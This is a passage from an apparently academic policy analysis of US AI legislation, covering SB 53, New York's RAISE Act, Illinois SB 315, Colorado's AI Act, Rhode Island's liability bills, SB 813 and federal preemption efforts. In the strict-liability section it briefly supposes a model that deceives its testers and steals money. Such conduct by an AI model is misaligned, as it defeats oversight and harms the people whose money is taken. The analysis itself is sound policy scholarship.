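The working group concluded that compute should serve at most as a first filter. It saw more promise in tests of dangerous abilities and measures of actual use, but acknowledged that neither was ready. The July version of SB 53 nevertheless used compute alone. The committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to spare startups, and the September amendments raised it to $500 million. Developers below that threshold have only lighter duties.

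The group had also called generic tests of company size undesirable, because a fairly small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model. It accepted revenue as a reasonable test where the aim is to protect startups. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised objections both to regulating models and to regulating their uses, and proposed regulating the largest developers as companies. The revenue test is a step toward that approach, but the committee's concern for startups explains it equally well.

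The group's clearest advice on thresholds was to make them easy to update, but the signed law's thresholds are harder to update than those in earlier versions. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed partly for lack of adaptability, would have let a state board change the scope by regulation, and the July text would have let the attorney general do so. Under the signed law, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, which takes effect only if the legislature passes it.

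### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the final California report. As passed, it banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it in the next session, as New York governors often do. The agreed amendments replaced much of the text with language based on SB 53. They removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a test based on training spending with a $500 million revenue test. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

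Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a bill by Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that all three states now use the same core template.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
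| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audits | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

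The later states copied the definitions and the framework most closely. Passages quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* show that Illinois copied some of California's sentences almost word for word. Both laws let a developer meet its disclosure duties through "a system card or model card", documents companies already publish with new models. Both also encourage disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", a phrase that two drafters are unlikely to have written independently. Illinois adapted other provisions, and its shorter deadline and higher penalty for repeat violations match New York's law, not California's. All three states gave the work to existing bodies, though New York created a new office within its financial regulator.

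The audits are Illinois's main addition. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, large developers must have an independent auditor assess their compliance with the law each year and publish a redacted version of the result. SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 had also required audits, and Bommasani and colleagues mention bills with annual audits that were before the Illinois and New York legislatures in 2025. Illinois legislators could have taken the provision from any of these bills without reading the California report.

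The same is true of nearly everything else in the Illinois law. If the working group influenced it, the influence probably came through California's statute. In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state rules.

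Think tanks on the right have partly joined that consensus. *Regulating the Frontier*, by John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The paper came out in October 2026, too late to shape any of the three laws, but states still drafting similar laws may use it.

### Did the report matter?

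A sceptic would say that Newsom signed SB 53 because it was weak enough for the industry to accept, and that the report gave him a pretext for changing his mind. The best evidence is his 2024 veto message, which objected that the earlier bill covered only the largest models and ignored the setting in which a system is used. Both objections also apply to SB 53, so if they had decided the matter in 2024, he should have vetoed the second bill as well. SB 53 had, however, dropped the ban on risky releases, the compulsory shutdown capability, the audits, the checks on cloud customers and most of the penalties.

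Companies had less to lose by then. Anthropic supported SB 53, and several large developers already published safety frameworks and were preparing for the EU's code of practice, which calls for similar ones. Events in New York also support the sceptic. Hochul commissioned no comparable report, yet she too signed a weaker law built on disclosure. Even the Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president co-led the working group, attributes the move from liability to transparency in several states partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Still, Hochul's law took its final text from SB 53, so New York isn't a clean test of what happens without a report.

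The sceptic is probably right about how strict the law is and mostly right about why Newsom signed it. But the matching details show that the working group supplied some of the law's content as well as some political cover. The group also seems to have set the timetable, since Wiener limited his bill to whistleblower protections and CalCompute until the final report was out. Messages between Wiener's office and the governor's from the spring of 2025 might show whether Newsom had made the report a condition of considering anything broader.

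The case fits three of the predictions drawn from Kingdon fairly well. Nearly every provision of SB 53 had circulated in bills, articles or company policies before 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action were promoting such a law before Wiener introduced either bill, although they were just as active in the year they lost. The report affected the law's contents more than whether California took up the subject, which Wiener had already raised in 2023.

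The prediction that an event or a political change opens the policy window fits SB 53 less well. No AI disaster preceded the bill, and the same governor and party were in power throughout. The closest thing to a window came from Newsom himself, who promised action in his veto message and named the people who would advise on it. Counting that as a window would make the theory almost impossible to disprove.

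Audits are the best test of whether politics decides which research becomes law. The working group argued for outside checks in June 2025, and California's legislators dropped the audits three months later to satisfy opponents. Less than a year after that, Illinois enacted them with the support of OpenAI, which had fought earlier bills of this kind, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). OpenAI described the spread of such laws as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the national standard. A company that expects to face similar laws everywhere has a reason to accept an audit in return for uniform rules. By 2026, more capable models had also made legislators more worried about the risks, so the change can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

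## State proposals that were delayed, replaced or not enacted

The Illinois audits show that a proposal can survive a defeat. Three other proposals have had less success. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Rhode Island legislators have twice set aside bills that would make AI developers pay for some injuries even if the developers had been careful. California did enact a plan for private bodies to assess AI systems, but only after removing the legal protection meant to attract companies. Unlike most bills, all three had a finished text, active promoters and earlier research behind them.

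### The sources of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 Act covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most of those businesses also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell people when they used AI. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, to a human if possible.

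In 2016, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in the *California Law Review* that software trained on past decisions can reproduce discrimination without anyone intending it, and that employment law often would not cover it. In 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies. A 2019 federal bill would have required large companies to do similar assessments, but Congress never passed it.

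The influence of federal documents is easier to prove. The Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights described algorithmic discrimination in 2022 as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" on grounds such as race or age. Colorado's Act refers to "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" people on similar grounds. The wording is too close to be a coincidence. Replacing "unjustified" with "unlawful" narrowed the duty by tying it to existing discrimination law. The Act also makes instrumental use of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from a federal standards agency, by naming it and offering a defence to companies that follow it and correct the violations they find.

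Much of the Colorado Act's text came through Connecticut. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led a multistate working group in which well over 100 lawmakers from most states discussed AI bills and tried to agree on common definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank funded by companies and foundations, provided a legislative subsidy by organising the meetings and bringing in experts. It described itself as a neutral convener. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored the Act, took part in the group, and his bill closely followed one that Maroney had introduced a few weeks earlier. Workday's model bill also required impact assessments, but the text search described earlier found no close match to it in either state. A researcher who compared the Act only with law review articles would miss most of this route.

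In the spring of 2024, Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's bill, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on the bill. Colorado's legislature passed Rodriguez's bill within a month of its introduction. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, with a letter urging legislators to improve it before it took effect. He objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas Barocas and Selbst had seen discrimination without intent as the central problem.

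### What replaced it

The Act was due to take effect in February 2026. A bill to amend it failed in May 2025. In a special session that August, legislators could agree only to postpone the start to 30 June 2026. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and groups worried about costs. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state.

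The final push came in April 2026, when the federal government joined xAI's lawsuit against the Act. Three days later, according to LawFuel, a magistrate judge granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement. The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The table draws mainly on comparisons in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

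| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | A "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Tools that "materially influence" one |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Yes | No |
| Notices and rights for consumers | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed rules from the attorney general | Optional | Compulsory |
| Start date | February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

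As of early December 2026, neither law is in force. The 2024 Act never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan confirms in *A view from DC* (2026). Its replacement will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Until then, older laws protect Coloradans, such as general discrimination law and the 2021 statute on insurers' algorithms.

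After the politics changed, legislators removed the duty of care and the impact assessments, the parts closest to recent scholarship on algorithms. They kept notices, explanations and the right to challenge a decision. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) likens this system to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which companies have decades of experience following. The retained provisions therefore fit Kingdon's tests of feasibility and cost.

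Part of the argument is now about the attorney general's rules, which will help determine what "materially influence" means. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft went further than the statute, and asked for at least another year to comply. But he acknowledged that officials had made several changes in response to comments from September. This is fairly good evidence that comments influenced the draft, since the Chamber had little reason to exaggerate how much officials had conceded.

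Colorado had a bill that could pass and a persistent sponsor, but its governor did not want the law. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) cites scrutiny from both Polis and the federal government as reasons for the retreat. The long wait before enforcement also hurt the Act, because companies could already estimate their costs but no rejected applicant had yet used the right to appeal. The Act therefore had organised opponents and hardly any beneficiaries. The EU's digital omnibus likewise delayed rules that had not yet taken effect and mostly left alone those already in force.

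### Weil's case for strict liability

Colorado's lawmakers tried to prevent harm by telling companies what precautions to take. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rather make developers pay for the harm and let them work out how to avoid it. He proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which was circulating by the time AXRP interviewed him about it in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

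He argues that a developer collects the profits from a powerful model while other people bear much of the risk. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can shift the cost of harm to the developer. But the injured person usually has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could take every accepted precaution, still release a dangerous model and owe nothing.

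Weil therefore proposes strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of someone struck by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite.

Even strict liability fails for the largest risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and the courts might not survive to order payment. Weil calls these risks uninsurable and thinks they account for most of the expected harm from AI. He proposes making developers pay for them in advance. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, to reflect the greater harm that was risked. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains how to calculate this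 sum so that developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a smaller accident with $20 million of damage. Under ordinary compensation the developer expects to pay only $400,000. To charge for the disaster as well, the court would need to add this amount after the smaller accident:

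$1 billion ÷ 0.02 = $50 billion

This is 2,500 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and American law normally allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Most developers also couldn't pay $50 billion, which helps to explain why Weil wants compulsory insurance as well. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises this proposal, under which the required insurance would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

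Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledged this in a discussion under his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would set higher damages for accidents when preventing them also makes a catastrophe less likely, so a developer would owe more for a model that deceives its testers and steals money than for one that misreads an X-ray. He conceded two further limits in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI. Some catastrophes may come without any smaller accident first, and courts can't sensibly hold a leading company responsible for provoking its rivals into a race.

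Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem, the risk that developers impose on others.

### Rhode Island's two bills

Three Rhode Island representatives introduced *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* on 29 January 2025, and state senators introduced a companion. The bill would have made developers of AI models strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using the model. It would have applied when the model did something that would be negligent, criminal or otherwise wrongful if a person had done it, and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could reasonably have anticipated the conduct.

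The Rhode Island bill combined ideas from at least two sources. Its definition of a covered model, including the thresholds for computing power and training cost, came from California's vetoed SB 1047. The bill seems to have been drafted in a hurry, because its definitions left a gap. If another company had spent $5 million fine-tuning a covered model, the result would have cost too much to count as a derivative and too little to count as a new covered model.

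The liability rule resembled Weil's proposal but left out punitive damages and insurance, its most original parts. It also gave developers a defence if the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same work. Someone who uses dynamite has no such defence, so the rule was closer to the one that makes employers liable for their employees' negligence. Another defence covered a "capabilities failure", in which the model merely performs worse than expected. The phrase comes from AI safety research rather than tort law, which suggests that someone familiar with AI safety helped with the text.

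Weil called the bill "carefully crafted" at a hearing 13 days after its introduction (*Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, 2025), and the sponsors quoted him in a press release that March. Neither statement shows that he worked on the draft. He probably influenced the bill, though, either directly or through the sponsors' reading, because his article came out first, its central idea matches the bill's, and he was publicly involved.

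The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), which says it represents 6,280 businesses, opposed the bill. The House committee held it for further study on the day of the hearing, as a Senate committee did with the companion bill in March. Rhode Island committees commonly use this step to shelve a bill without voting it down.

The sponsors tried again in February 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) was much broader, covering AI systems of any size and injuries to users as well. But it turned the defence based on human care into an "absolute defense", even against claims under existing law. If careless testing had left a fault in a driving system, the developer could have escaped an ordinary negligence claim by showing that the system drove as well as a careful person. The bill would therefore have left some injured people worse off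 than they were under existing law. It also still referred to a "covered model", although the drafters had deleted the definition.

Opponents also reused text. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) told the committee that the new bill applied to "certain" models and to harm to non-users, but only the 2025 version did. The committee held the new bill for further study on 26 March, and a letter about it from the technology trade group TechNet (2026) is dated six days later.

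Few other states have taken up liability. The Future of Privacy Forum classed only 2.5 per cent of the AI bills it tracked in 2025 as liability bills. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would extend product liability to AI. Those bills take a different legal route, and a general interest in making companies pay doesn't establish a link to Weil.

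Rhode Island had an expert advocate and willing sponsors, but no accident of the kind Weil's theory relies on. Legislators had to weigh a hypothetical harm against costs that businesses could identify. Weil says in the same post that most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the plan's political chances. The proposal's changing text was another weakness.

### Licensed private regulators

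In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a law professor then at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, proposed "regulatory markets" as a way to regulate AI without expecting governments to keep up with the technology. A government would set outcomes, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show their methods would achieve them. Every company covered would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

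Private regulators could compete by being lenient, because the companies they regulate are also their customers. Hadfield's plan relies on government checks to prevent this, so it still needs officials who can tell whether a private regulator is doing its job.

Policy analyst Dean Ball's private-governance framework, discussed earlier, would make participation voluntary. Companies that met a licensed body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Ball published the paper in April 2025, a few weeks after a similar plan appeared in a California bill, so the paper itself wasn't the bill's source, though its ideas may have circulated earlier.

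That bill was SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. Its sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that says in its *Open Letter* that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, an interview with Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman, presents the bill as a version of their system. Fathom gave the role of Hadfield's government licensing authority to the attorney general, who would designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. It also replaced her compulsory purchase with a reward, a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional.

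The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sharply criticised this reward. Its analyst gave the example of a company that notices safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The analyst also warned of a race to the bottom and noted that the attorney general would have to designate at least one organisation but couldn't change its plan. Fathom had told the committee that only a handful of groups were qualified, and that it was one of them. The proposal had come from legal scholarship, but the analyst also used legal scholarship to argue against it, quoting a law journal article on European rules to support the case for liability.

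Trial lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill because of the shield, while technology trade groups objected to a new set of state standards. A group of academics and other experts supported the bill, and the free-market Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* gave it qualified approval. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to reduce the shield to a presumption of due care that evidence could overcome. The bill stalled in another committee that May, and the Senate passed a rewritten version 31 to 7 in January 2026.

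| Proposal | Must companies take part? | What they gain | Who oversees the private bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark, 2019 | Yes | Permission to operate | Government licensing authority |
| SB 813, March 2025 | No | Near-total defence to injury and damage claims | Attorney general |
| SB 813, as amended April 2025 | No | Presumption of due care | Attorney general, with power to make rules |
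| SB 813, January 2026 | No | No legal protection | New state commission |
| SB 813, signed September 2026 | No | A court may consider an audit | Government Operations Agency |

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is roughly what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill, said the law already allowed when they argued in 2025 that courts could take compliance with good standards into account.

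Business groups also changed the text. In July 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce complained that no seven-member commission could know enough to write standards for every use of AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) suggested relying more on the existing agency or on specialist working groups. The final law replaces the commission with both the agency and working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies.

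Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law and a companion, AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. A software trade association opposed both. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) found that Fathom was promoting the original bargain, certification in return for some legal immunity, to legislators in other states. By mid-2026, Ohio had a similar bill and a Connecticut bill included a pilot programme. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. The draft is closer to Hadfield's plan than any version of SB 813 was, because companies couldn't opt out.

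### Whether multiple streams explains the outcomes

Most state AI bills fail, so Rhode Island's result hardly needs a special explanation. The multiple streams framework offers three possible causes: the absence of an accident, organised opposition and an unstable draft. Any of them might have been enough, but one state's experience can't show which mattered, so here the framework only labels the failure without explaining it.

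Colorado and Connecticut make a better comparison because they considered similar bills in the same spring, with help from the same network. Both bills reached the agenda, but the governors' responses led to different outcomes. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer's distinction between agenda and decision windows describes this well, but no one could have used it to predict that Polis would sign a bill he distrusted. By the time of the later repeal, outside pressure and an approaching deadline had changed the politics, even though Polis was still governor and Democrats still controlled the legislature. Only the details of the negotiations and the lawsuit show how this happened.

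The framework is most useful for SB 813, which went from stalled to signed with the same author, sponsor and state. Bargaining explains part of this change. Trial lawyers and children's advocates were among the bill's opponents in 2025, but neither group appears in the Assembly committee's list of July 2026, by which time the shield had been removed. Bargaining doesn't explain why legislators still wanted a bill that had lost its main incentive. California had repeatedly dropped compulsory AI audits from other bills, and business groups had objected that there were no recognised auditors or standards. The committee's analysis suggests that legislators wanted the bill because Fathom's proposal, first offered as a way to reward safe developers, could now help to solve that problem. The proposal was what Kingdon calls a solution in search of a problem, and the committee's records show the two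 being joined.

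## The proposal to stop states from regulating AI

Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws. The first attempt resembled a proposal published a year earlier by Adam Thierer, the R Street fellow who also argued for a right to compute.

### Thierer's learning period

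The R Street Institute published Thierer's proposal on 29 May 2024, twelve days after Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act. He asked Congress for a "learning period" moratorium, a temporary freeze on new AI rules while lawmakers learned which problems needed them. The freeze would have bound the federal government as well as the states. It would have blocked any new general AI regulator, licensing schemes, open-ended liability, and state laws that hindered a national market. Existing law would still have applied to AI, and states would have kept some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement.

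Much of this had precedents, some of which Thierer cited. A 1998 law had stopped states from singling out internet commerce for tax, and a 2004 law had held back federal safety rules for commercial spaceflight, a pause already known in that industry as a learning period. In March 2024, Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm recommended regulating AI as lightly as the internet was regulated in the 1990s. In testimony that month, posted on the R Street Institute's website, Thierer warned against putting innovators in a "regulatory cage". But in later writing he dates the moratorium itself to the May paper.

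Within a week, Thierer (2024) recommended it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. That December, in the podcast *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), he discussed the report of a House task force on AI co-chaired by the California Republican Jay Obernolte. His main complaint was that the report did too little about the growing patchwork of state laws.

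In April 2025 Thierer took the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had asked for comments on privacy and AI. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), he wrote that full preemption would be best but that Congress might not agree on a federal framework. He therefore proposed a moratorium that would, at a minimum, stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models.

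### The ten-year moratorium

Five weeks later, on 11 May 2025, the same committee released a budget text that included a moratorium. Zweifel-Keegan's *Policy analysis* quotes the central clause, which barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems. The text exempted laws that treated AI like comparable technology. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority but may include only budgetary matters, so the committee attached the clause to $500 million for AI at the Commerce Department. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May.

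Fairly good evidence links the proposal to Thierer. Three days before the text appeared, Cruz asked four technology executives whether they would support "a 10 year learning period" on state regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records OpenAI's Sam Altman replying that he wasn't sure what that meant, which suggests that the phrase wasn't yet common in AI policy. Zweifel-Keegan writes that Cruz had adopted R Street's language. But Microsoft's Brad Smith connected the question to Cruz's own op-ed with Gramm, so Cruz may have taken only the phrase from Thierer.

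Thierer said he had floated the idea in 2024 but hadn't written any of the bill's language, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) reports that the committee's chairman credited Obernolte as instrumental in the drafting. The bill also differed from Thierer's plan by leaving the federal government free to regulate and by covering state laws already in force, whereas he had written mainly about new ones. He didn't mention ten years in either his 2024 paper or his April filing. He probably supplied the idea of a freeze that didn't depend on Congress first agreeing on rules, while others decided its scope and length.

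Obernolte gave his reasons at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 21 May. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, and he recalled that states with their own privacy laws had become the chief opponents of a federal one. He wanted Congress to act before the same thing happened with AI. He said that nobody wanted the freeze to last ten years, but that a long one would get everyone to negotiate. In February 2026 he called it "a messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He may have said this to play down the defeat, but both statements describe the freeze as a way to make Congress legislate, which is a different purpose from Thierer's.

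Industry lobbying is also well documented, but mostly for the period after the House vote. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that lobbyists for large technology companies were pressing the Senate for the ten-year ban in June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the clause's inclusion "a stunning demonstration of their ascendant influence". Thierer had already drawn on industry arguments in his April filing, which quotes Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had opposed SB 1047, on the cost of state laws to startups. Thierer and the firm were making the same case to lawmakers who mostly agreed with both, so the public evidence can't show which of them mattered more.

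### The Senate vote

Senators turned the ban into a condition on broadband money. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, states would have had to comply to get a share of $500 million in new funding, and accepting any of it would have put their share of an older $42.5 billion programme at risk. Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters, including Cruz, voted for removal once they knew they had lost.

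The opponents included 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general, according to Gundani (2025). Tennessee's 2024 law against cloning musicians' voices without permission might never have passed under such a freeze, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*, which proposed a narrower ban, reports that more than 140 organisations signed an open letter against the original. In R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*, Thierer blamed the defeat on "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans.

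### The executive order and the Commerce Clause

House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instead. In it, he directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws, and asked for a legislative proposal that would leave child safety, data centres and state purchasing of AI to the states. The broadband threat came from the Senate's version of the moratorium, and Thierer's paper contained nothing similar.

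The order named interference with interstate commerce as one ground for the lawsuits. Hardly anyone disputes that Congress may use its power over interstate commerce to override state AI laws. AEI, the free-market think tank, relied on that power when it defended the moratorium. Obernolte has called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue", and before passing the moratorium the House changed it to cover AI systems "entered into interstate commerce", as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports.

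The claim that state AI laws are unconstitutional even when Congress has done nothing is much more doubtful. Courts do read the Commerce Clause as limiting the states even then, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Thierer's filing called California's vetoed SB 1047 constitutionally problematic because it would have regulated developers outside the state. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who has written with Thierer, stresses that the federal system limits the states as well as the federal government (Frazier 2025, in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*).

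Scholars had rejected similar arguments about the internet long before. Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2001 that the doctrine leaves states considerable room to regulate online activity. In 2023 Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh added that websites can now tell where their users are and apply different rules in different states. The Supreme Court made such challenges harder that year in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*. It let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if it has large effects outside the state.

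These replies work better for some AI laws than for others. A company can give chatbot users in one state a special warning, but it can't easily train a separate frontier model for each state, so a law on how companies develop models is more likely to change what they do everywhere. Still, a claim that California's and New York's laws favour local business would be weak, because the laws apply equally to local companies and many of the largest developers are Californian.

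A more basic doubt is whether the order could stop states from regulating AI by itself. Federal statutes and valid federal regulations can preempt state law, but a president's policy announcement alone can't. A president also can't normally attach conditions to grants without authorisation from Congress, as a federal appeals court held in 2018 in a dispute over money for cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers. The order itself asks for legislation, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that it is enough on its own.

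The Justice Department formed the task force in January 2026. Colorado's AI Act was suspended that April at the request of both sides in xAI's lawsuit, so the suspension didn't test the interstate-commerce argument. The threat of litigation may have helped to change Colorado's law without any court accepting the legal theory behind the litigation.

### Preemption with federal duties

In February 2026 Obernolte said that Congress should pass preemption and federal rules "in the same piece of legislation". The White House published its legislative framework in March, combining preemption with federal measures on child safety and other subjects. On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that contained both preemption and federal rules.

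The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft defines a catastrophic risk partly by the death or injury of more than 50 people. Both thresholds also appear in California's SB 53, one of the laws the draft would displace. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" that law and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards.

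The preempted area is close to the minimum that Thierer's 2025 filing proposed, but most of the federal duties come from the state laws he wanted to stop. His 2024 paper accepted transparency rules, which fall well short of a system of licensed auditors and daily fines.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Length | Federal rules attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer, May 2024 | New laws that obstruct a national market | Not stated | None, and a freeze on new ones |
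| House bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws | 10 years | None |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Similar, with more exceptions | 5 years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that officials consider burdensome | No end date | None directly, but a request for a bill |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development | 3 years | Safety frameworks, audits, whistleblower protection |
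| Senate talks, September 2026 | Not published | Not published | Duty of care, power to block releases |

The Senate talks moved even further from the original proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters, reports that Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Sixteen months earlier, Cruz had asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. Companies could challenge a block in court, but the bill is still close to the kind of permission system that Thierer's moratorium was meant to prevent.

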